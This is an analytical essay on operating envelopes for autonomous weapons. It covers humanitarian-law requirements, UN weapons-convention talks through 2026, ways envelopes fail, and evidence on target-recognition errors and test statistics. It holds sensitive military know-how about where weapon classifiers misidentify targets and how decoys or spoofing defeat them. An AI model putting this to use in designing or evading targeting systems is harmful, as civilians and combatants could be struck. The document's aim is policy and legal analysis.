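# Operating limits for autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries and changing battlefields

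## What an operating envelope is and why weapons law asks for one

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It fires when its sensors register something that matches a stored description of a target, which the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* calls a "target profile". The profile might be the shape, radar signature, or speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user knows what kind of thing the weapon will hit, but not which one, nor exactly when and where.

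This definition covers some old and simple devices, such as landmines. It also covers the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears. It does not require artificial intelligence, though newer designs often use it. It excludes drones that steer themselves while a person picks the target, and software that only suggests targets to an officer.

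An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which a weapon's makers have tested it and intend soldiers to use it. The term comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it can fly safely. The envelope for a hypothetical radar-hunting drone might be open desert with wind below a certain speed, no civilian radar within fifty kilometres, and no friendly radar on the same frequencies.

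Discussions of such limits involve two properties that are easy to confuse, reliability and predictability. Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs as intended under stated conditions. Predictability is how well the user can anticipate what the weapon will do, and what effects it will have, in a given use. An anti-personnel mine is very reliable, since it explodes when someone steps on it, but its predictability is poor, because the soldier who buries it cannot know whether an enemy or a farmer will step on it, or in which year. Conversely, a batch of shells in which one in twenty fails to explode is not very reliable, but a gunner who knows that rate can anticipate the effects of a barrage quite well.

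A reliability figure such as "hits the right target 95 per cent of the time" means little without an operating envelope, which states the conditions under which the figure holds. Predicting how the weapon will behave requires both the envelope and knowledge of what the weapon will actually encounter.

### The same idea in automated driving

Car engineers have the most developed version of the idea. SAE International, an engineering society, calls it the operational design domain in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation. The term means the conditions in which a particular driving system is designed to operate, including restrictions of place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. J3016's scale of automation uses the domain to distinguish Level 4 cars, which drive with nobody ready to take over but only inside their domain,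 from Level 5 cars, which would have no such limits.

ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, gives a way to describe the domain using three groups of conditions: scenery (types of road, junctions, special zones), environmental conditions (rain, fog, light, radio connection) and dynamic elements (the surrounding traffic and the car's own speed). An engineer can give most entries a number or a yes-or-no value, and an independent tester can check the car against them.

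California's robotaxi permits are an example. In September 2021 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to run a commercial service in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog. On the same day it allowed Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, to operate in parts of San Francisco only between ten at night and six in the morning, at no more than 30 miles per hour. The two companies had different domains in the same city because a domain describes a driving system and its record more than a place. Waymo also stayed well within its permit, and did not offer the public rides on freeways until November 2025.

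### What roads provide and battlefields do not

These domains rely on an unstated assumption that the roads are mapped and will stay much as the map shows them. A robotaxi company surveys its streets before it opens and can correct for exceptions such as roadworks. Some military settings are similar, because a navy knows what open sea looks like and an army can survey the perimeter of its own base. On a front line, however, shelling removes landmarks within hours, and each side tries to deny the other its radio and satellite signals.

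Other road users also help. They make mistakes, but they mostly follow the rules and very few want the car to fail, so last year's accident statistics are a fair guide to this year's. But in the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco who did want the cars to fail found that a traffic cone on the bonnet was enough to immobilise a robotaxi. In war, a weapon normally faces an adaptive adversary, an enemy who observes how it behaves and changes conduct to defeat or misdirect it. The means listed by the ICRC are hacking, spoofing (replacing a true signal with a false one), deception, and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's own systems. It concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Such an adversary also makes the environment non-stationary, meaning that the environment's statistics change over time, so past test results may stop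 applying.

A robotaxi company can keep out of a city until its cars are ready, or suspend service in a storm, and lose only fares. Commanders have some of this freedom and use it. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. It adds that many of the weapons are fixed in place and almost all are supervised by an operator who can intervene. Landmines are the exception. But the enemy also influences where the fighting happens, and a commander who leaves a weapon switched off because conditions have drifted outside its envelope may lose lives as a result.

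The last support is the safe stop, which J3016 calls the "minimal risk condition". When a Level 4 car leaves its domain or breaks down, it brings itself to a stable halt. Even on a road this can go wrong if the car has poor information about its surroundings. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It failed to detect that she was underneath it, tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about six metres.

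A weapon in flight has no way to stop that is safe in all conditions. A gun on a ship can stop firing, though the ship may then be hit, but a loitering munition cannot halt in mid-air. It can fly home if it has the fuel and can locate its base, or it can crash, dive into ground it has classified as empty, or self-destruct. Each of those choices is safe only if certain facts about the surroundings hold, and the weapon may need to stop because it can no longer verify them. A mine cannot stop at all unless its designers built in a timer.

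Combat has no cooperative traffic. How much it lacks the other conditions that cars rely on depends on the weapon and the place, so the comparison with cars does not settle whether an envelope can work in war.

### Why the law cares about prediction

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has almost no rules specific to autonomous weapons, apart from those on landmines, but two of its broader bans apply. Customary law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that a user cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids indiscriminate attacks, even when the weapon itself is lawful.

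According to the ICRC, a weapon passes the first ban only if it can be used lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. The second ban requires the attacker to comply in the specific circumstances of a particular attack. To apply the first, a reviewer has to state the expected circumstances, which already make up most of an operating envelope. Applying the second means looking at the circumstances of the day, and it helps a great deal to have an envelope to compare them with.

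The ICRC goes further because of its view on when an attack begins, a point on which lawyers disagree. It holds that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that starts when a human activates the weapon, since no human judges anything after that moment. On this view, the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, whoever or whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and period of activity, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes during that period. Nobody can do that for an open-ended mission, so the ICRC says the assessment is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, which reduce the possible outcomes to a number a person can think through. It proposes constraints on the type of target, the presence of civilians, and time, area and scale.

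The ICRC holds that using a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing" if its workings prevent the user from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, because the user may hope that it hits a tank but is not aiming it at one. The ICRC is chiefly concerned with weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after the attack has begun, and with complex swarms. Designers can describe the joint behaviour of such a swarm only through probability distributions that depend on anticipated inputs from the environment. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably foresee the swarm's effects, and concludes that it would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

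The argument about swarms is weaker than it looks if it rests on probability alone. Gunners also know only the distribution of where their shells will fall, and nobody calls artillery indiscriminate by nature for that reason. The argument depends on the word "anticipated". A shell's scatter follows from wind, barrel wear and propellant, which an enemy can do little about. The scatter of a weapon that reacts to its sensors depends on what those sensors can detect around them, and the enemy controls much of that. The distribution holds for the inputs the testers had in mind, and an envelope is supposed to specify those inputs.

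Some governments think existing law already does enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for extra restrictions or prohibitions, that autonomous weapons had large advantages, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of them, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This position disputes whether anyone else should prescribe how an attacker directs a weapon, but not that the attacker must be able to direct it.

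### What states have agreed so far

This argument takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Its members decided in 2013 to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons, began them in 2014, and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group). Progress was slow because the convention works by consensus. A single country can block what every other country accepts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), which names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have done so most. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold its own meeting on the subject.

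The idea of an envelope appeared in the expert group's papers well before the latest round. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group's 2023 conclusions referred to limiting targets, duration and scope. From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. One version, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have had states ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects.

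That version did not mention predictability or reliability by name, and Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that observers complained about the gap in January 2026. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026) that nobody can understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable and reliable. By July both words were in the draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep two provisions. Paragraph 32 would have prohibited any use in which the effects of an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC saw the two together as turning the old bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practical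 requirements.

Some states questioned the words in the last week of talks, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), again a machine transcript, records part of the exchange. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with drones, called the requirement "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user wants a predictable and reliable weapon. Mexico and Peru also supported it. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the words set, and joined France and Australia in wanting "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of them. The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely. It proposed keeping "predictable" but adding "sufficiently" before it.

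The expert group nonetheless removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version of its report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran past midnight. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

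The remaining requirement is weaker. Presenting the report a week later, in den Bosch described its measures for reducing risk as based on a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This is less demanding than predictability, because a user can understand that a weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles in dust and still launch it into dust. The requirement presupposes that somebody has worked out what the different circumstances are and what the weapon does in each, so it still calls for something like an envelope, though not for any particular level of performance. The older bans still bind states, and a legal case for envelopes now has to rest on them.

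The report also characterises the weapons it covers. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day's session, the chair stated for the record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, so coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, that formation is a specific group of targets. If they have named only a class of objects and the system determines which members to engage, the system is still covered.

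None of this is binding yet. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that its references to human control do not mean constant direct control. The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Its president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and A News reports that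 a binding protocol is among the options.

### Three ways an envelope can fail

Sceptics of operating envelopes argue that war removes the conditions that make them work for cars. They say a written envelope describes conditions on the test range, which the enemy has every reason to avoid, so a commander who trusts it is worse off than one who never had it. Defenders reply that an envelope only has to cover one use, perhaps an hour over one strait against one kind of ship, and that armed forces already run their missile-defence guns on roughly that basis. The two sides often have different weapons in mind. The charge that envelopes are "illusory" adds to the confusion because it combines three independent claims, each of which can be checked.

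The first claim is that the conditions that matter cannot be written down. Wind speed can be, but "no civilians nearby" is harder to specify, and whether a building or a bus is currently serving the enemy is harder still. The ICRC makes a version of this point when it separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from ordinary objects that become targets only through their use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and commuters by the time of the strike. The claim can be tested by giving the written envelope to people who did not draft it and seeing whether they place the same situations inside and outside it. Failures in the field provide another test. If they keep tracing back to a factor the envelope left out, the envelope was incomplete.

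The second is that nobody can tell whether the conditions hold. An envelope may state precisely that the weapon needs a true satellite position, while an enemy feeds it a false one that looks normal. The wording is fine in that case, but the instruments don't detect the false signal. An exercise can expose this problem by having one team interfere with the surroundings, then comparing the weapon's readings and its operators' beliefs about the conditions with what the referees know.

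The third claim is that staying within the envelope does not predict what the weapon does. Even when every stated condition is known to be met, the weapon can still hit the wrong thing, because its functioning has changed since the tests or because the enemy has found a decoy that works in fine weather on flat ground. Testers can check this and measure the size of the problem by comparing the weapon's error rate in ordinary conditions with its error rate against people paid to fool it, staying inside the same envelope both times.

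A single accident can involve more than one of these failures. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. Soldiers fired the missile, so the weapon was not acting autonomously, but they relied on the system's classification of the jet as a radar-homing missile. The British board of inquiry judged the criteria for that classification too broad, which is a failure to specify the right conditions. It also thought that the jet's identification transponder had probably stopped working. The battery could not tell a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder from a hostile one, which is a failure to know whether a condition held. A narrower target profile would have addressed only the first failure.

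## How the physical setting decides what can be specified

The writer of an operating envelope must list in advance what the weapon's sensors may encounter and which conditions change how those things look. The length of that list depends heavily on where the weapon will operate. The table gives rough, typical values for six settings.

| Setting | Objects present | How distinct military signatures are | How fast the scene changes | How far sensors see |
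|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Warships, merchant ships, fishing boats | High for large warships, low for small attack craft | Minutes to hours | About 30 km for a ship's radar, limited by the horizon |
| Undersea | Submarines, wrecks, cables, repair craft, whales | Good if the navy has a recording of that class, otherwise poor | Slowly, though water layers shift | Anything from under one to tens of kilometres |
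| High-altitude air | Airliners, military aircraft, missiles, balloons | High for missiles, lower for aircraft in level flight | An aircraft covers 15 km a minute | Hundreds of kilometres |
| Desert and open land | Vehicles, tents, herds, wrecks | High for tanks, almost none for pickup trucks | Hours, or minutes in dust | Several kilometres |
| Forest and bad weather | The same objects, partly hidden | Low, because branches and fog blur outlines | Minutes for weather, months for foliage | Tens to hundreds of metres for a camera |
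| City | Almost anything | Often none | Seconds for people and traffic | To the next corner |

The settings do not rank in the same order in every column. Radar detects targets at the longest range in the upper air, but an airliner and a bomber flying level can return similar echoes. The seabed changes slowly, but sound bends between layers of warm and cold water, so a submarine can hide beneath a layer.

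The weapon matters as much as the place, because a designer only has to worry about objects that could set it off.

### A gun that fires at incoming missiles

Weapons that defend the ship or vehicle carrying them have the shortest envelopes. The best-known example is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that entered service on warships in 1980. In automatic mode, its computer fires the gun if a radar contact is approaching, is moving at a speed between a lower and an upper limit, and is on a course that could hit the ship.

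To write the envelope, a designer asks what else could pass those checks. Few things could over open water. Ships are too slow, and airliners cruise about ten kilometres up on courses that do not lead down to the ship. The remaining possibilities are friendly aircraft, debris and chaff, the clouds of metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles. Accidents have helped to identify these false targets. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the battleship. In 1996 the gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. Each case adds a short rule to the envelope, such as keeping automatic mode off while a friendly aircraft is inside the gun's arc.

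The list stays short because the checks measure motion. A missile has to fly fast towards the ship to hit it, whatever its shape, its colour or the season. Rough seas and heavy rain add false echoes, but a fishing boat still moves much more slowly than a missile.

The short engagement time also helps. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds, and very little else can enter that space in that time. But the gun may stay in automatic mode for hours, and the crew has to watch the surrounding air and water throughout. Five seconds is also too short for an operator to weigh up a single shot, so in practice most human supervision consists of choosing when to switch automatic mode on and off.

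Active protection systems apply the same logic to tanks. Israel's Trophy has radar panels on each side of the vehicle, and when its computer calculates that an incoming rocket will hit, a launcher fires a burst of metal pellets into the rocket's path. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres arrives in under a second, so the crew cannot approve each shot. Hardly anything except a weapon flies at a tank that fast, even in a city. The envelope must also require that nobody on foot is close to the vehicle on the side where the pellets fly. The radar does not check for that, so soldiers have to keep their distance, and in a crowded street the crew may not know who is standing there.

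This best case is harder to maintain against small drones. A quadcopter carrying a grenade may approach at 20 metres a second, about as fast as a bird, and a friendly drone may fly at the same speed. If the designer lowers the minimum speed for a target to include the quadcopter, birds and friendly drones could also set off the gun, so the system has to rely partly on appearance to tell them apart. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested drone detectors on several collections of thermal images. On one collection, the share of detections that were false rose from 3 per cent, when the detector had trained on images from that same collection, to 76 per cent when it had trained on another. At the chosen confidence level, the detectors also missed more than half of the drones in every pairing of training and test collections. The collections differ in camera and distance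 as well as scenery, and some contain labelling errors, so the figures cannot be attributed to the surroundings alone. A real defence would also use radar, but an envelope for shooting at drones is still much longer than one for shooting at missiles, even on the same mount.

### A munition that searches for vehicles

A loitering munition that hunts vehicles on land has almost none of the gun's advantages. The Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small rotor drone that can fly for about half an hour, is one system of this general type. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it against retreating troops and convoys, and said it could attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer denies that it strikes without an operator's command. Suppose an army sets a drone like this to find and strike enemy armoured vehicles by itself.

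The designer has to start with the trigger. A parked tank has no speed or course to measure, so the drone must rely on appearance. The designer therefore needs a description of every armoured vehicle the enemy has, from above and from each side, with the engine hot and cold, under nets or branches, and with the metal cages that crews weld on against drones. Appearance does not show which side a tank belongs to, because Russia and Ukraine both use tanks of the T-72 family, so the operating limits must also include a line on the map with no friendly vehicles beyond it.

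The drone might also mistake objects such as tractors, excavators, lorries and burnt-out tanks for targets, and its designer does not know which of these it will fly over. At 70 kilometres an hour, with a view 500 metres wide, the drone covers about 17 square kilometres in half an hour. By contrast, the gun's designer had to consider only what might fly at one ship.

The background also changes every image. Ten kinds of ground, four seasons, three times of day and four viewing angles make 480 combinations for each type of vehicle, not counting rain. A designer can reduce the number by restricting the drone to, say, dry steppe on summer mornings. Those limits would be usable, but the fighting would seldom take place within them.

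Some facts do not appear in the image. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research in June 2026, describes fictional battles involving a state called Alpha, most of them in a war with its neighbour Beta. It gives each battle a set of variables with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. In one scenario, Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy driving along a farming corridor in low light. The convoy has two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles is carrying special munitions or air-defence parts, and Alpha does not know which.

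An envelope for the two armoured vehicles looks feasible, for instance at the canal bridge where Alpha plans its attack, before the convoy reaches a more populated stretch. The cargo trucks are harder, since in the adverse version they resemble ordinary freight lorries. No envelope can cover the vehicle carrying the munitions, which Alpha most wants to hit, because its cargo is what makes it a target and from outside it looks like the civilian lorries on the same road.

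### What new ground, angles and seasons do to recognition

Researchers can measure how much a change of background matters, but most of the public evidence concerns civilian vehicles. *YOLOatr* (2025) attributes the lack of large labelled infrared datasets of military objects to confidentiality.

For more than 25 years, the standard test for recognising vehicles in radar images was MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that an American programme collected in the 1990s, mostly on grass at a single location. Neural networks now score about 99 per cent on it. Researchers have warned since 2004 that part of the score comes from the grass, because the training and test images share the same ground. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this again with a modern network by blacking out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and leaving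 a border 16 pixels wide. The network still named the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a larger and more varied dataset to replace MSTAR. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, and varied the radar's downward angle. The project took a year and a half. Most flights took place at night, in light wind and without rain, so the dataset covers a range of terrain and angles but little variation in weather.

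Shaya trained the network on the sandstone and bare-soil images and tested it on the other three scenes. It identified the vehicle correctly in 96.8 per cent of images held back from the training scenes, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from the new scenes, where guessing would give 2.5. With the vehicle blacked out, it scored 75.6 per cent on the familiar ground and 6.9 per cent on the new ground, so much of what it had learned was about the background and was of little use elsewhere. Showing it only a square around each vehicle raised the score on the new scenes to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but hiding most of it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only 45, so about two thirds of the cropped image was still ground. Buildings and trees can also hide a vehicle from the radar or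 cast shadows on it, as Liu and colleagues observe, and cropping cannot undo that.

These figures do not measure how often a weapon would hit the wrong thing. The network had to choose among 40 types, some of them similar small cars, which is harder than telling a tank from a bus. The training images were also less varied than their number suggests. The 384 images of each vehicle type in the sandstone scene show it from only 48 directions, in two frequency bands and four polarisations. If near-copies of one view were in both the training and test sets, the 96.8 per cent overstates the network's accuracy. A weapons maker with more varied images would do better on new ground, though nobody has published by how much. Adding general radar images did not help here. Shaya also tested a network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds, and it scored 16.8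 per cent on the new scenes.

The viewing angle matters about as much as the ground. With the number of training images held constant, Shaya found an average accuracy of 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent when tested at that angle.

This loss is easier to account for in an envelope than the loss from new terrain, because a drone can measure the angle at which it is looking down. The designer can forbid it to fire when that angle is too far from any in its library. Shaya suggests a similar rule for image analysis, in which the computer passes the image to a person when the difference in angle is large. An autonomous weapon would have to hold fire instead. On hilly ground the rule also needs a terrain map, because a slope changes the angle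 at which the drone sees a parked vehicle.

Another of Shaya's experiments indicates that gaps in the library are more dangerous. Shaya gave the network images of 30 types of vehicle at two angles and of ten other types at only one, then tested it at the angle where the ten were missing. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the missing types 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. The partly filled library made things worse because the network used the angle as a clue to the type of vehicle. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 familiar types.

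The design exaggerates the problem somewhat because the network could not answer "none of these". But weapons on land will often encounter objects that were missing from their training images. An army can hope to collect images of most enemy tanks, but its library will always lack some of the tractors, fire engines and home-made trailers in a foreign countryside. A weapon may well misclassify one of these as something it was trained to recognize.

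Season and time of day also affect detection. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) reports trials of landmine detection with colour and thermal cameras on drones in January and May. The trials measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and is higher when a detector finds more mines with fewer false alarms. It averaged 50.8 per cent on January afternoons and 29.3 per cent at noon in May. Even for plastic anti-tank mines, the easiest kind to detect, it ranged from 76.2 per cent at noon in January to 51.2 per cent at noon in May. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for infrared images of vehicles, which vary with place, altitude, weather and time of day, both within and between collections.

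Nobody in any of these experiments was trying to fool the detector.

### Whether the sea, the air and the desert are easy

People who defend operating envelopes often point to the sea and the desert, with some reason. Few civilians live there, sight lines are long, and few other things look like a destroyer or a column of tanks. A weapon that strikes only large warships far from any trade route may need an envelope not much more detailed than the Phalanx's.

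Maritime safety rules require merchant ships above 300 tons on international voyages to broadcast their identity by radio. Many fishing boats carry no such transmitter, though, and a warship may switch its own off, so a silent contact could be either. Persi Paoli and colleagues base one scenario on this difficulty. Beta's missile boats come out of coastal shoals to attack a convoy, and in the adverse version the convoy's defenders see several radar contacts that could be missile boats or fishing vessels. An autonomous weapon could go by distance and behaviour, striking whatever closes on the convoy, but a fishing boat running for harbour might do that too. The compendium leaves open whether these criteria give the reasonable certainty the law demands.

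In another scenario, Beta wants to deny a strait to Alpha's navy and considers placing autonomous weapons there that strike warships as they enter. This envelope depends on a library of the sounds, magnetic fields and hull shapes of Alpha's ships. In the favourable version, Beta has verified recordings of every class it expects. In the adverse version, the library is incomplete or out of date, and naval and commercial ships have very similar signatures. In the uncertain version, which is perhaps the most realistic, Beta has good recordings of some classes and none of others, much like Shaya's partly filled library. Evidence about radar images of cars may not carry over to ships, but it gives Beta a reason to test how its weapon responds to a ship that is missing from the library.

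In the undersea scenario, Alpha is hunting a submarine beside a fibre-optic cable that also serves neutral states. Sound reflecting off the seabed creates false contacts. In the uncertain version, a second contact near the cable may be a maintenance craft.

The compendium's first seven naval scenarios have between five and seven variables each, and its scenario of an attack on a block of flats has seven. The compendium uses one template throughout, so these counts are weak evidence, but they suggest that moving out to sea removes fewer conditions than one might expect. The setting makes more difference to whether anyone can establish those conditions. A navy can order shipping out of a lane and then check whether it has left. In the city scenario, Beta has a command post, two platoons and an anti-tank team on different floors of three neighbouring apartment buildings. Its soldiers may move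 between floors during the attack, smoke is drifting past the windows, and civilians may still be living on the lower floors. A designer could describe the buildings, but the radar and thermal experiments don't support a profile that separates one floor from another, or a soldier at a window from a resident.

High altitude has the same weakness as the sea. Airliners fly there, and people have mistaken them for threats in airspace that no one had closed. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its crew thought the aircraft was a fighter, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176. Humans made both decisions, so the cases are not evidence about autonomous weapons as such, but they show that an aircraft's track,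 which works well for identifying incoming missiles, can be a poor guide for telling one kind of aeroplane from another.

In the desert, the target is often hard to specify. Many armed groups fight from pickup trucks, which farmers and traders also drive, and there is little in the empty landscape to help tell them apart. Thermal cameras are also less effective around dawn and dusk, when the sand and a parked vehicle can reach the same temperature. In any setting, a target profile that lists few features is easier for an enemy to imitate with a decoy.

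A weapon's operating limits can be stated briefly when the target does something that nothing else in the area does, or when somebody keeps everything else out of the area. Current practice relies on both. The ICRC notes that where an area is not already free of civilians, armed forces mostly keep them out with barriers or other measures. The settings that are easiest to specify are therefore partly man-made. It is hard for a sensor to check that no civilians are present, but a patrolled fence, or a navy that closes and watches a stretch of sea, can keep them out for a while.

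This also limits what we can conclude from the good record of defensive guns. The ICRC warns that armed forces are using autonomous weapons, including offensive ones such as loitering munitions, against more types of targets and in more situations. Loitering munitions go to where the enemy is, often on ground that the user does not control and cannot fence off.

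## Testing against chance and testing against an adversary

Once an army has written a weapon's operating limits, it has to show that the weapon works within them, usually by counting trials and failures. What that count proves depends on how the conditions of each trial arose. Testers choose the conditions on a test range, but in the field some arise by chance, such as fog or a passing lorry, and the enemy creates others on purpose. The standard mathematics of testing assumes that the same process sets the conditions in both places.

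### What a clean record proves

A short test often misses a small failure rate, so a weapon that passes one without a failure may still fail occasionally. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make this record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the rule of three, which bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence after n trials without a failure. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand. The 95 per cent confidence means that a tester who uses this method on many weapons will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty.

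The weapons convention already contains a limit of this size. Its protocol on mines, amended in 1996, requires that no more than one in a thousand remotely delivered anti-personnel mines still work after 120 days. A manufacturer could support a claim to meet that limit by leaving 3,000 mines out for 120 days and finding that none still worked. The claim is testable because whether a mine still works depends on its timer and battery, over which the enemy has little influence.

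The table gives the highest failure rate that fits each test record at 95 per cent confidence.

| Trials | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Few programmes can afford 3,000 firings of a real weapon. Thirty firings without a failure, a respectable number for a large missile, are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says range restrictions, security, safety requirements and cost limit live testing, and it wants more investment in simulation to supplement it.

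A simulator can run 3,000 engagements in a night, but the bound of 0.1 per cent then applies to the software inside the simulator. It applies to the weapon only to the extent that the simulator accurately reproduces dust, glare and sensor noise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) recommends that test plans state when and how far testers will rely on simulation, and how they will validate it.

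It is also easy to run trials that are not independent. If a drone flies 3,000 passes over the same ten parked vehicles, most of the same things could go wrong on every pass, so the record may be worth little more than ten trials. Testers must also decide what counts as one trial, such as one object examined or one flight. If the weapon fails on 0.1 per cent of the objects it examines, and the mistakes are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake on a flight over 200 objects.

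Failures in the field may not be independent. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that weapons of the same type can share a failure mode, so that large numbers of them fail at once, and that a single weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. An average failure rate does not capture this, because one wrong strike a day for a year gives the same yearly average as 365 wrong strikes on one foggy morning.

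### When use differs from the test

The rule of three bounds the failure rate under the conditions of the test. This bound applies in the field only if the same conditions occur there in the same proportions. Otherwise, a weaker bound holds, based on the total variation distance between the conditions in testing and those in real use. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each condition's share of the trials and its share of real use. It runs from 0, when the two mixtures are identical, to 1, when they have no condition in common. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in the test by at most this distance, because the distance is the share of real use that has no counterpart in the tests, and at worst the weapon fails every time in that share.

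Suppose a weapon fails 0.1 per cent of the time in tests, where nine trials in ten take place in clear air and one in ten in dust. The army then sends it to a region where dust blows four days in ten. The distance between the test conditions and the field conditions is 0.3, so the distance bound allows a failure rate of up to 30.1 per cent.

That is far too pessimistic here, because the tests included some dust. If the overall failure rate was 0.1 per cent, the rate in dust was at most 1 per cent, so the rate in the dusty region is at most 0.4 per cent. In general, if no condition is more than k times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate rises at most k-fold. Testers therefore have a reason to include much more bad weather than they expect the weapon to meet.

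The ratio bound gives no protection against a condition that never appeared in the tests. If the weapon had flown only in clear air during testing, the distance would be 0.4, and the test results could not rule out a failure rate of about 40 per cent. Shaya's radar network, which failed on most images from new ground, is a measured example of a larger mismatch. If each scene counts as a condition, the two sets of scenes did not overlap, so the distance was 1 and there was no useful bound.

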